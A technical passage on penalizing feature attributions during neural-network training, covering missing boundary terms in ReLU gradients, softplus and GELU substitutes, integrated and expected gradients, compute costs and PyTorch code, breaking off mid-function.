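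In the earlier network with two inputs and one ReLU unit (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2, b = 0, x = (1, −0.4), h = 0.2), the penalty on the slope for x₂ has a gradient of 4 with respect to w₂ and 0 with respect to w₁ and b.

Gradient descent on this penalty shrinks w₂ toward zero, but closing the gate also removes the slope. Lowering b by slightly more than 0.2 or lowering w₁ below 0.8 closes the gate, and the penalty drops from 4 to 0 at once. The zero gradients for b and w₁ don't reflect either possibility, because the penalty is constant in both parameters until the gate closes. Even the gradient for w₂ describes the penalty only while the gate is open. If w₂ rises, the penalty climbs to 6.25 at w₂ = 2.5 and then drops to 0, since h = 1 − 0.4w₂ is no longer positive.

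In a deeper network, a penalty on logit gradients likewise shrinks or rebalances the weights along active paths, the chains of open units that connect a feature to the output. The penalty never pushes a unit to switch off. Units still switch during training, but only because the task loss moves the biases and every weight update changes h.

A user would not always want the missing signal. In this example, closing the gate removes the network's use of both x₁ and x₂ and leaves an output of zero, while shrinking w₂ removes only the use of x₂. When a mask marks only some features as irrelevant, the remaining part of the gradient is more selective than the missing part. The missing signal matters more when switching a unit off is a good solution, for instance when the unit responds only to the unwanted feature.

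### Why other targets reach the biases

Varga and colleagues noticed that the logit gradients are piecewise constant in the biases and concluded that gradient-based penalties do not update the biases. This holds for their logit-gradient penalties but not for the loss-gradient penalty they also tested. The loss gradient weights the logit gradients by the errors p − y, which depend on the biases through the logits.

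If the small network's output is the single logit of a two-class model, its value of 0.2 gives class 1 a probability of p = 0.55. If class 1 is the correct label, the derivative of the loss with respect to x₂ is (0.55 − 1) × 2 = −0.90, and the penalty is its square, 0.81. The derivative of the penalty with respect to b is −0.89, so gradient descent raises b. If class 0 is correct, the penalty is 1.21 and its derivative with respect to b is 1.09, so gradient descent lowers b.

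These gradients come from the error's dependence on b, not from the kink. In both cases, the change to b moves the logit toward the correct label, which reduces the error and so shrinks the loss gradient, while the logit's slope on x₂ stays at 2. With label 1, the update raises h and moves the unit further from switching off. With label 0, the update moves the unit closer to switching off, but its size does not depend on the penalty's jump to zero at that point.

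Penalties on the probabilities themselves behave similarly. The slope of p with respect to x₂ is 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, so gradient descent on its square moves the bias toward more confident predictions. Ross and colleagues' penalty on the sum of log-probabilities can instead move the bias toward equal probabilities, where the penalty is zero. A nonzero bias gradient is therefore not evidence that a penalty is changing which features the network uses.

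### Jumps in the penalty

The flat stretches and sudden drops could themselves cause problems, because gradient descent normally assumes a loss without jumps. Varga and colleagues describe a gradient penalty on a network with piecewise linear activations as a discontinuous, piecewise multilinear function of the weights. However, they reported no optimization problems that they could trace to the jumps, and speculated that the penalty is close enough to continuous for gradient descent to work.

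To show the jumps, Etmann trained a small network on 1,500 points between −π and π, with their sines as targets and an ordinary squared loss. The network had two hidden ReLU layers, of 8 and 5 units, and a linear output. Etmann then froze the trained parameters, varied one weight and one bias of the second hidden layer, and plotted the slope of the output at a single input, x ≈ 1.02. The plots against the weight and the bias both showed straight segments separated by jumps, and the segments were flat for the bias.

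The derivative of the squared output slope was zero everywhere with respect to the bias, and piecewise linear with a jump with respect to the weight. The squared loss slope gave jumps in the same places, but its derivative with respect to the bias was no longer zero everywhere. An optimizer that works on one example at a time can therefore get very different gradients just before and just after a unit switches.

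Etmann then averaged each penalty over a random batch of 256 points. A unit switches at a slightly different parameter value for each point, so the average has many more jumps, but each is only 1/256 as large. A drop of 4 in one example's penalty, as in the small network, lowers the batch average by 0.016. The jumps were still visible in the plots, but they were so close together that the curves were almost smooth. This supports Etmann's explanation of why such penalties train successfully with ReLU, but only indirectly, because the experiment examined the landscape around one tiny network and did not train anything with a penalty.

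When the penalty is on the output's slope, though, its computed derivative with respect to the bias is zero on each of the 256 examples, so the averaged derivative is also zero. Yet the averaged penalty does depend on the bias, because changing the bias changes the share of examples on which the unit is open.

### The boundary term

*Differentiable Integer Linear Programming is not Differentiable* (2026) gives a minimal example of this discrepancy. Let a quantity equal t when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below t, and 0 otherwise. Its average is t × t = t², whose derivative is 2t. But the derivative on a single draw is 1 if the number fell below t and 0 if it did not, so the derivatives average to only t. The missing t comes from the draws that the threshold crosses as t changes.

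The gates of a ReLU network create thresholds of the same kind, and the corresponding correction for an attribution penalty takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a parameter θ increases by a small amount dθ. The penalty changes smoothly on inputs whose gates stay the same, and automatic differentiation captures this part. But unit i also moves by (∂hᵢ/∂θ)dθ, so a thin layer of inputs on which hᵢ was close to zero crosses the kink. The share of the data in that layer is the density of hᵢ at zero times the distance moved, and on each of those inputs the penalty jumps. Adding up the two effects gives

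∂/∂θ E[P] = E[∂P/∂θ] + Σᵢ ρᵢ(0) · E[ΔᵢP · ∂hᵢ/∂θ | hᵢ = 0]

Here E is the average over the data distribution, ρᵢ(0) is the density of hᵢ at zero, and ΔᵢP is the penalty with gate i just open minus the penalty with it just closed. The sum over units is the boundary term. The formula assumes the inputs have a smooth distribution, so that hᵢ has a density at zero.

The task loss depends on the same gates but has no boundary term. A ReLU's output approaches zero from both sides of the kink, so the loss does not jump when a unit switches, and Δᵢ is zero. A penalty on the slope does jump, because the slope changes from 0 to 1 at the kink.

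In the small network, let x₂ stay at −0.4 and let x₁ vary uniformly between −0.2 and 1.8. Then h is uniform between −1 and 1, its density at zero is 0.5, and the unit is open on half of the inputs. The average penalty on the slope for x₂ is 2. The jump is ΔP = w₂² = 4, and the kink lies at x₁ = 0.8, so the gradients are:

| Parameter | Automatic differentiation | Boundary term | True gradient of the average |
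|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0 | 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1.6 |
| w₂ | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 4 × 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.8 | 1.2 |
| b | 0 | 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

One can check the last row without the formula. For small b, the unit is open on a fraction (1 + b)/2 of the inputs, so the average penalty is 2 + 2b and its derivative with respect to b is 2. The average penalty is most sensitive to the bias, but automatic differentiation returns a derivative of zero for it.

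The computed gradient can even have the wrong sign. With w₁ and b fixed, the average penalty is 0.9w₂² − 0.2w₂³ for w₂ between 0 and 4.5. At w₂ = 4, the unit is open on only a tenth of the inputs, and the average penalty is 1.6. Automatic differentiation returns a gradient of 0.8, so gradient descent lowers w₂. This opens the unit on more inputs, and the average penalty rises to 2.7 at w₂ = 3 before it starts to fall.

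Larger batches do not fix this. With a finite training set, the averaged penalty is a step function of b, and automatic differentiation correctly returns zero, the slope of the current step. With 1,000 examples from the distribution above, lowering b by 0.1 switches the unit off on about 50 of them. Each switch lowers the average by 0.004, for a total drop of 0.2, which matches the true slope of 2. More examples make the steps smaller, but every step stays flat. Larger batches therefore reduce the instability that concerned Etmann but do not restore the boundary term. A penalty on a path attribution averages slopes along a line, so it also has boundary terms at the kinks on that line.

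### The same error in other fields

Published work on the boundary term comes from fields with other kinds of discontinuous model. Lee, Yu and Yang (2018), in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, studied variational inference, which fits a simple probability distribution to a complicated one by following gradients estimated from random samples. Their main theorem splits the true gradient into an average within the smooth regions and an integral over the boundaries between them. They also show that the boundaries can matter even though a random sample almost never lands on one. In their example, a one-dimensional model with a single jump, the usual estimate averages −θ, while the true gradient is −θ − 10.5 exp(−θ²/2)/√(2π). At θ = 0, these are zero and about −4.2.

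Rendering and finance have the same problem. In rendering, the edge of an object moves across a pixel as the camera moves, and *Real Cameras are Radiometric* (2026) notes that automatic differentiation of a sampled image misses this movement's contribution to the derivative. Renderers estimate it by placing extra samples on the edges. In finance, some contracts pay a fixed sum only if a price ends above a threshold. *Unbiased Monte Carlo Greeks for Discontinuous Payoffs* (2026) derives a computable boundary term for such contracts. It also notes that the alternative, recomputing the value at two nearby parameter settings, has a variance inversely proportional to the distance between the settings.

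Their corrections are hard to transfer to a deep network. The method of Lee and colleagues is efficient when the boundaries are flat and their equations are known. In a ReLU network, the first layer meets these conditions because its kinks are flat surfaces in input space, but the surfaces of later units bend wherever an earlier unit switches. The network may also have millions of units, and the formula requires inputs that lie exactly on each surface, which a training set does not contain.

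### Evidence that the missing term matters

In the sense of distributions, the second derivative of ReLU is a Dirac delta rather than zero, an infinitely narrow spike at the kink with a total area of 1. Unlu and Aitchison ruled out ReLU because training almost never evaluates a unit at exactly zero and so misses this spike. They were right that the gradient is missing a term, but that alone does not make the rest of it useless.

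Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) ran the closest experimental test in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*. They penalized the norm of the parameter gradient, not the input gradient, in networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Without the penalty, a ResNet-50 reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet with either ReLU or GELU, a smooth activation function with a similar shape. As the penalty's weight rose to 0.1, accuracy improved with GELU and fell with ReLU.

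To test whether the second derivative was responsible, they changed it without changing the networks' outputs. Their "augmented ReLU" computes the ordinary ReLU and its ordinary slope, but its second derivative is replaced with a narrow bell curve around zero, with an area of 1, instead of the spike. Their "diminished GELU" keeps the ordinary GELU and its slope but sets the second derivative to zero. With the penalty, the augmented ReLU nearly matched GELU, and the diminished GELU did about as badly as plain ReLU. This is strong evidence that the missing term caused the difference, because each pair of networks differed only in the second derivative used by the software.

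The same substitution would recover the boundary term for an attribution penalty in the small network. With a bell curve of standard deviation 0.1, the average bias gradient over the inputs above is 2, the true value. A narrower curve blurs the kink less but makes the gradient noisier, because fewer inputs contribute, each with a larger value. In a batch of 256, about 51 inputs lie within two standard deviations of the kink when the standard deviation is 0.1, but only about 5 do when it is 0.01. Dauphin and colleagues saw a corresponding effect when they made GELU progressively sharper. Accuracy fell with the penalty but did not change without it.

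Dauphin and colleagues' result does not carry over directly to attributions, because the two kinds of penalty lose different second derivatives in a ReLU network. The failure they found was also specific to penalties that differentiate a gradient exactly. Sharpness-aware minimization, a related method that compares gradients at two points in parameter space, worked with both ReLU and GELU. They attribute this to the method's finite steps, which in effect integrate over the second derivatives instead of evaluating them at a single point.

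## Softplus and other smooth replacements for ReLU

The usual way to supply the second derivative that ReLU lacks is to replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of nearly the same shape:

softplus(h) = log(1 + exp(βh)) / β

The slope of softplus is the sigmoid σ = 1/(1 + exp(−βh)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its second derivative is βσ(1 − σ), which peaks at h = 0 with a value of β/4. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU. Their outputs differ by at most log(2)/β, which is 0.14 at β = 5 and 0.014 at β = 50. But their slopes differ by almost 0.5 close to the kink, whatever β is, and by less than 0.01 only where |h| exceeds about 4.6/β.

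A softplus unit therefore has a partly open gate. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, prove for a one-layer network that the softplus slope equals the ReLU slope averaged over random noise in the input. In the small network with two inputs, h = 0.2 and the ReLU gate is open. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.36 shifted h, the gate would stay open 73% of the time. That amount of noise corresponds to β = 5, where the softplus slope σ is also 0.73.

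### The small network with softplus

The network is now f = softplus(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), again with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2, b = 0 and x = (1, −0.4). Its slope on the unwanted feature x₂ is w₂σ, so the penalty is P = w₂²σ². Its derivatives are

∂P/∂b = 2w₂²σ · βσ(1 − σ)

∂P/∂w₂ = 2w₂σ² + 2w₂²σ · βσ(1 − σ) · x₂

| Activation | Slope on x₂ | Penalty | Gradient for b | Gradient for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.77 |
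| Softplus, β = 5 | 1.46 | 2.14 | 5.75 | −0.16 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.76 | 3.10 | 7.40 | 0.14 |
| Softplus, β = 50 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.018 | 3.99 |
| ReLU | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

At β = 50 the gradients are almost the same as ReLU's. At β = 5 the bias has a large gradient, and the gradient for w₂ changes sign, so gradient descent raises the weight on the feature it is supposed to suppress. Lowering w₂ would shrink the slope directly, which contributes 2.14 to the gradient. But because x₂ is negative, lowering w₂ would also raise h and open the gate further, which contributes −2.30.

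One step on the penalty alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes b from 0 to −0.57, w₁ from 1 to 0.43 and w₂ from 2 to 2.02. This lowers h to −0.96 and the penalty from 2.14 to 0.0003. The same step with ReLU lowered w₂ to 1.6 and the penalty only to 2.56.

The softplus step lowered the attribution far more, but it did so by closing the gate. The slope on x₁, which was not meant to change, also fell from 0.73 to 0.004. On a different input, (1, 0.4), the gate is still mostly open, and the slope on x₂ fell only from 2.00 to 1.94. Smoothing thus gives gradient descent a second way to lower an attribution, and on a single example it can be the easier one. In real training, the task loss penalizes closing a useful unit, and other examples in the batch also affect the same weights.

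The extra gradient is still correct for the average penalty. When x₁ varies as before, h is uniform between −1 and 1, and the true derivative of the average ReLU penalty with respect to b is 2. Automatic differentiation of the ReLU network gives 0, but with softplus the average gradient for b is 1.97 at β = 5 and 2.00 at β = 50.

A large β makes this gradient noisy, as a narrow bell curve does in the augmented ReLU. At β = 50, nearly all of the gradient comes from the 9% of inputs with |h| below 0.092. A small β spreads the gradient over more inputs, but the penalty then applies to a noticeably different attribution.

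### Altering inputs and measuring interactions

In some of the best-known work with softplus, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) left the network's weights fixed and looked for small changes to an image that would alter its explanation but barely change the classifier's output. Gradient descent on the image needs the derivative of the explanation with respect to the input. For gradient explanations this is the input Hessian, which vanishes in a ReLU network. They therefore optimized the image on a softplus copy of the network. The altered images also worked on the original ReLU network for all six explanation methods they tried.

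A smooth activation is indispensable here, whereas an attribution penalty can train a ReLU network without one.

The same work proposes a defence that replaces ReLU with softplus, using a β of about 1, when computing explanations for an already trained network. This limits how fast the explanation can change with the input. It takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas averaging over noisy copies of the image typically takes 10 to 50 of each.

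Janizek and colleagues swapped the activations of trained networks for another purpose, which was to measure how much one feature changes the attribution of another. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients to integrated gradients, so it needs the input Hessian at many points between a reference input and the input. No retraining is necessary. For a one-layer network, they show that the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to β². Lowering β from 50 to 10 cuts this bound by a factor of 25, but it also moves the measured network further from the one that was trained. (Their printed formula has exp(−βx) where softplus needs exp(βx).)

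*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses input Hessians to find groups of interacting pixels. Softplus gave noisy interaction patterns, so the paper switched to an earlier formula from Zhang and colleagues, which is √(z² + τ) for z ≥ 0 and z + √(z² + τ) for z < 0, with τ = 0.001. The paper prints the derivatives of these expressions as the replacement for ReLU, which is easy to misread.

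This formula would be a poor choice for training with an attribution penalty. Its two pieces meet at z = 0, but the slope rises to 1 just below zero, jumps down to 0 and rises to 1 again. Automatic differentiation includes both rises in the second derivative but not the jump, so it would count every switch of a unit twice. The single expression (z + √(z² + τ))/2 has no such jump. At τ = 0.001 its second derivative peaks at 15.8, the same as for softplus with β = 63.

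### Training with softplus

Training with smooth activations changes the network itself, so any loss of accuracy matters. In 2020 Dombrowski and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to make explanations stable under small changes to the input. An explanation can change by at most the largest norm of the input Hessian times the distance the input moves. They bound this norm by β/4 times an expression that depends only on the sizes of the weight matrices.

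For the small network the expression is w₁² + w₂² = 5, so the bound is 6.25 at β = 5 and 62.5 at β = 50. The actual norms at x = (1, −0.4) are 4.9 at β = 5 and 0.01 at β = 50. The norm at β = 50 is tiny because a sharp softplus has almost all its curvature close to the kink, and this input is away from it. The bound is much larger because it holds for every input, including the worst one.

To test stability, they added noise to all 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range, and correlated the gradient explanations before and after. With the same weight decay for all networks, they found:

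| Activation | Test accuracy | Correlation of explanations | Norm of input Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 88.6% | 0.45 | not defined |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 88.8% | 0.49 | 92 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 88.8% | 0.53 | 60 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 86.8% | 0.63 | 28 |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 85.4% | 0.67 | 17 |

A β of 5 or 10 did not reduce accuracy but improved stability only slightly. Penalizing the Hessian directly helped much more. Estimating the Hessian's squared norm from its product with a random vector avoided one backward pass per pixel. With β = 10 and no weight decay, this penalty raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.73, and accuracy stayed at about 85.7%. In these experiments, then, softplus helped mainly by making a curvature penalty possible.

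*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested softplus against deliberate attacks and measured what share of the 8 or 50 most important features stayed in the top 8 or 50. On three tabular datasets, softplus raised this share from 83–88% to 95–99.5%. On CIFAR-10 it rose only from 66.5% to 67.2%, and on a dataset of brain networks it fell from 45.5% to 42.5%. The CIFAR-10 networks started from trained ReLU networks and had at most ten further epochs with softplus, which may have been too few to change them much. None of these softplus networks had a penalty on particular features, so neither group's results show whether such a penalty works better with softplus than with ReLU.

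A value of β that works in one network may not suit another, because only the product βh matters. Dombrowski and colleagues show that rescaling the weights can exactly offset a change in β. In a network with one hidden layer, changing β from 50 to 5 leaves the function unchanged if one multiplies the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and divides the last layer's weights by 10. Training could in principle undo the smoothing this way, but in their experiments it did not, and networks trained with different values of β ended up with weights of similar size. Adding an attribution penalty affects the weights in a new way, though, so the typical size of h is worth checking during training.

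### Putting ReLU back after training

A user may want to train with softplus and deploy with ReLU, perhaps because the original model used ReLU. At β = 5, this switch can have a large effect. Each unit's output drops by up to 0.14, so if a unit in the next layer adds 100 such outputs with weights of 0.1, its h could fall by 1.4, enough to close its gate.

Replacing softplus with ReLU can change the attribution even where it barely changes the outputs. Suppose two hidden units pass on the unwanted feature with strengths 3 and −2, and have h = 0.08 and h = 0.44. With β = 5, their softplus gates are 0.6 and 0.9, so the total slope is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.9 = 0 and the penalty is zero. With ReLU, both gates are 1 because h is positive, and the slope becomes 3 − 2 = 1. A softplus with β = 50 would have given a slope of 0.95 at the same values of h, and training would have corrected the slope.

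Evidence on how often this happens is thin and indirect. The altered images of 2019 kept their effect when ReLU was restored, but the weights there had been trained with ReLU from the start and only the image was fitted to softplus. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) is closer because its attacks change the weights. They train a model to produce manipulated explanations, using softplus during the manipulation and ReLU to evaluate the result. However, an attacker needs the explanation to look a certain way, while an attribution penalty is meant to reduce a feature's influence, and achieving the first does not guarantee the second. The stability results of 2020 don't bear on the question because those networks were also tested with softplus.

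The check takes little compute. It involves computing the penalty on held-out data with softplus and again with ReLU. If the penalty is higher with ReLU, one can keep softplus in the deployed model, raise β towards the end of training, or finish with some epochs of ReLU. Finishing with ReLU loses the boundary term, but the weights still receive a gradient.

### A second derivative without a new activation

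One can also leave the ReLU network exactly as it is and change only the rule for differentiating the gate. Dauphin and colleagues did this in their augmented ReLU, which uses this bell curve in place of zero:

β/√(2π) · exp(−β²h²/2)

In PyTorch this takes two custom functions:

```python
class Gate(torch.autograd.Function):
    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, h, beta):
        ctx.save_for_backward(h)
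        ctx.beta = beta
        return (h > 0).to(h.dtype)

    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, g):
        (h,) = ctx.saved_tensors
        b = ctx.beta
        bell = b / math.sqrt(2 * math.pi) * torch.exp(-0.5 * (b * h) ** 2)
        return g * bell, None

class AugmentedReLU(torch.autograd.Function):
    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, h, beta):
        ctx.save_for_backward(h)
        ctx.beta = beta
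        return h.clamp(min=0)

    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, g):
        (h,) = ctx.saved_tensors
        return g * Gate.apply(h, ctx.beta), None
```

The outputs and input gradients are those of ReLU, so the penalty applies to the network's actual attribution and no activation needs to be swapped back. The bell curve is used only when a program differentiates the input gradient. In the small network with β = 5, the penalty is 4, as with ReLU, and its gradient is 9.68 with respect to b and 0.13 with respect to w₂. The penalty therefore pushes the gate closed just as strongly as with softplus.

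Dauphin and colleagues tested smooth replacements for ReLU only with a penalty on parameter gradients, so their results do not show whether replacing ReLU makes a model rely less on an unwanted feature. Their sharpened GELU, h · Φ(βh), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, did even worse than plain ReLU at large β.

### Networks that already use GELU or SiLU

Many transformers already use a smooth activation, such as GELU, h · Φ(h), or SiLU, h · σ(h), with β = 1 in the sigmoid, so they need no replacement. In these networks, automatic differentiation gives the full gradient of an attribution penalty, including the part that a ReLU network loses at its kinks. The input Hessian is generally not zero, so a logit penalty needs the forward-backward pass that a ReLU network can skip.

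The side effects of smoothing are then part of the model. At h = 0 the second derivative is 0.80 for GELU, the same as for softplus with β = 3.2, and 0.5 for SiLU, the same as for softplus with β = 2. In the small network, the penalty with GELU is 1.73, and its gradients are 4.03 for b and 0.12 for w₂. With SiLU the penalty is 1.44 and the gradients are 2.35 and 0.50. With both activations, gradient descent mostly lowers h and changes the weight on x₂ only a little.

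Neither function is monotonic. GELU falls to a minimum of −0.17 at h = −0.75, then rises back towards zero as h becomes more negative. Its slope is zero at the minimum, so a penalty on the squared slope can move a unit to that point and keep it there. The unit's penalty is then zero, but the unit still responds to the feature. With w₂ = 2, raising x₂ by 0.88 moves h from −0.75 to 1 and raises the unit's output by 1.01.

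## Integrated gradients in the training loss and ways to afford them

A penalty on the slope can also miss a feature in a ReLU network, as it does at the minimum of GELU. The output can saturate, meaning that it rises with a feature up to some point and then stays flat. Beyond that point the input gradient is zero, even if the feature produced the whole output.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

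f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x)

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though setting the feature to 0 would lower the output to 0. A penalty on the input gradient is also 0 at x = 2, and so is its derivative with respect to every parameter. A model can therefore depend entirely on a forbidden feature without being penalized, as long as the training examples lie on the flat part.

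### Averaging the gradient along a line

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a reference input x′, such as a black image. (Many papers call the reference a baseline.) It averages the input gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with 0 as the reference, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

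In general, the attributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate over α gives the total change in the output, and each term integrates to one feature's attribution. This still holds for ReLU networks, because the output is continuous and the line normally crosses the kinks only at isolated points.

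The earlier network with two inputs, f = relu(x₁ + 2x₂), has an output of 0.2 at x = (1, −0.4). With (0, 0) as the reference, the gate is open along the whole line, and the attributions are 1 and −0.8. With (0, 0.5) as the reference, where the output is 1, the attributions are 1 and −1.8. Each pair adds up to the change in output from the reference to the input, but the attribution to x₂ more than doubles in size. A feature that has the same value in the input and the reference always gets an attribution of zero, so if the reference is a black image, black pixels add nothing to a penalty on integrated gradients.

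Integrated gradients give a saturated feature a nonzero penalty, but following the penalty's gradient may not lower it. Suppose the network is f = 1 − relu(1 − wx) with w = 1, and the penalty is the square of the attribution at x = 2. The true derivative of the penalty with respect to w is 0, because the output at x = 2 is 1 for every w above 0.5. Automatic differentiation computes a derivative of 2 because it keeps the gates fixed, which omits the boundary term from the kink's movement. Raising w makes the slope steeper but also moves the kink closer to the reference, and the two effects cancel.

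In this case the error is useful. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent lowers w from 1 to 0.8, 0.55 and then 0.19. The attribution stays at 1 for two steps and drops to 0.37 at the third, when x = 2 is no longer on the flat part. Smoothing, which restores a missing signal in other cases, would remove a helpful one here. With softplus at β = 5, the exact gradient of the penalty is only 0.027, so training would barely start.

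### The number of gradients

A program approximates the integral with a sum over m points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in output, and using more points if they don't. For a translation model, they used 100 to 1,000 points.

Integrated gradients still takes hundreds of points or more on language models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) settled on 500 points for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its 128 references and 2,048 for the other five. Both papers explained models that were already trained, so they had to compute each gradient but not differentiate it.

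A penalty on integrated gradients requires double backpropagation at every point on the integration path. In a network with L linear layers, each point takes 4L − 1 large linear operations, and the task loss at the training input takes another 2L − 1. With 50 layers, an ordinary step takes 99 operations. A penalized step takes 4,079 with 20 points, about 41 times as many, and 59,799 with 300 points, about 604 times as many.

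Memory also grows with m if the program keeps the records of all the points at once. To avoid this, the program can first compute the attributions without recording anything, then compute the derivative of the penalty with respect to each attribution. With these derivatives held fixed, it can run double backpropagation on one point at a time and add up the results. The gradient is exact, and the extra work is one forward and one backward pass per point.

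The usual evidence for the high price is a thirtyfold slowdown reported by Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*. They trained a small convolutional network to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia talk pages. Without a penalty, the network gave the sentence "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic. They added the term

Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the integrated-gradients attribution of word i and tᵢ is a target. The target was 0 for words that name an identity, and the other words carried no penalty.

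Liu and Avci's original paper confirms the thirtyfold slowdown. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, training took 1 minute without the penalty and 30 minutes with it, using 50 points per attribution. With 10 points it took 6 minutes, so the time was nearly proportional to the number of gradients. Counting operations predicts a slowdown of more than a hundredfold for 50 points. The measured slowdown was smaller, probably because such a small network leaves much of a V100 idle in ordinary training. The penalized networks also reached their best performance in later epochs, so getting to the best model took more than 30 times as long.

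Liu and Avci also left out part of the gradient. A text model turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, which is both an input to the rest of the network and a set of trainable parameters. Differentiating the attribution with respect to the embeddings would involve the input Hessian, which attribution penalties otherwise avoid. They treated the points on the line as constants, so the penalty never updated the embeddings directly. They did this partly for speed and partly because they believed that differentiating the interpolation would break the axioms that integrated gradients satisfy. The second reason is doubtful, because the axioms concern the values of the attributions, which are the same however the program differentiates the loss.

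With the penalty, the probability for "I am gay" fell to 14.1%, and accuracy on the original comments rose from 95.5% to 95.8%. On artificial sentences that combine fixed templates with different identity words, the AUC rose from 0.885 to 0.952. The differences in false positive rates between identity words, summed over all the words, fell from 2.77 to 0.01. Replacing every identity word with the same token also removed these differences, but it lowered accuracy on the original comments to 93.9%. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their penalty also makes the classifier disregard an identity word when someone uses it as an insult.

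They also used the penalty to increase attributions, with a target of 1 for a list of toxic words. The penalized classifier was much more accurate than the ordinary classifier when trained on only 1% or 5% of the data. With more data the advantage shrank, because the ordinary classifier learned to use those words without the penalty.

In follow-up work, *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) averages each word's attributions over all classes before comparing them with the targets. Integrated gradients are linear in the output, so this average equals the attribution of the average output. If the outputs are probabilities, their average is constant, so every attribution is zero. If they are logits, the network can meet any target by adding the same function to every logit, which leaves its predictions unchanged. The formula as written therefore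 does not constrain how the classifier chooses between classes. Penalizing each class separately, as Liu and Avci's general formula does, avoids both problems.

### Penalizing for fewer steps

One way to save time is to apply the penalty only at the end of training. Liu and Avci trained a classifier without the penalty, then fine-tuned it with the penalty for two epochs. Its AUC on the template sentences was 0.925, lower than the 0.952 from applying the penalty in all ten epochs, but the differences in false positive rates were gone. By their timings, two epochs take about 6 minutes instead of 30.

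Another way to reduce the computation is to skip the attribution penalty on most training steps. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) applies it only once every 20 steps and reports that this works as well as applying it at every step. With 50 points per attribution, a 50-layer network would then average about 6 times the operations of ordinary training instead of about 100 times. However, the paper's result is for a different kind of attribution, which is found by a search without second derivatives. Nobody seems to have tested this schedule with integrated gradients.

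The same paper shows that training a large model leaves little time or memory for computing many gradients per step. On one NVIDIA A100, an epoch of ImageNet training with a vision transformer took 2.6 hours and used 33.7 GB of memory. A competing penalty that needs second-order gradients raised this to 5.4 hours and 64.2 GB.

### Expected gradients

Erion and colleagues reduced the number of gradients per step by treating the attribution as an average that training can sample. They started from the difficulty of choosing a reference. Instead of picking one, they averaged integrated gradients over references drawn from the training data:

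EGᵢ(x) = E over x′ of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα ]

An integral from 0 to 1 is the same as an average over a random number α that is uniform between 0 and 1. The two averages therefore merge into one:

EGᵢ(x) = E over x′ and α of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) ]

This attribution is called expected gradients. To estimate it, a program draws k random pairs of a reference and a position on the line, computes the expression in brackets for each pair and averages the results. The estimate of the attribution is unbiased even when k = 1.

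Expected gradients satisfy a modified form of completeness, in which the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the references. If the two references used above for the small network are equally likely, the expected gradients are 1 and −1.3. They add up to −0.3, which is the output of 0.2 minus the average reference output of 0.5.

For a fixed number of gradients, drawing a new reference for each one is best. Several points on the same line share a reference, so they average out the randomness in α but not the randomness in x′. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that one point per reference works well because the path is straight, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is known exactly. The paper's own method uses curved paths, along which a change in one feature also changes the features it causes. This method has to estimate the direction of the path from neighbouring points,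 so it benefits from more points per reference.

The position must also be random, because the standard sum for integrated gradients places its points at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, and a saturated feature again gets an attribution of zero. With a random position and 0 as the reference, the saturated feature at x = 2 gets an attribution of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 1. The squares, 4 and 0, average to 2, however, while the square of the correct value is 1.

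In training, the references cost nothing to load. Erion and colleagues shift the current batch by one place, so that each example gets its neighbour as a reference, and repeat this with k different shifts. In PyTorch, for the logit of the correct class:

```python
def expected_gradients(model, x, y, k=1):
    total = 0
    for shift in range(1, k + 1):
        ref = x.roll(shift, dims=0)
        a = torch.rand(len(x), *[1] * (x.dim() - 1), device=x.device)
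        z = (ref + a * (x - ref)).requires_grad_(True)
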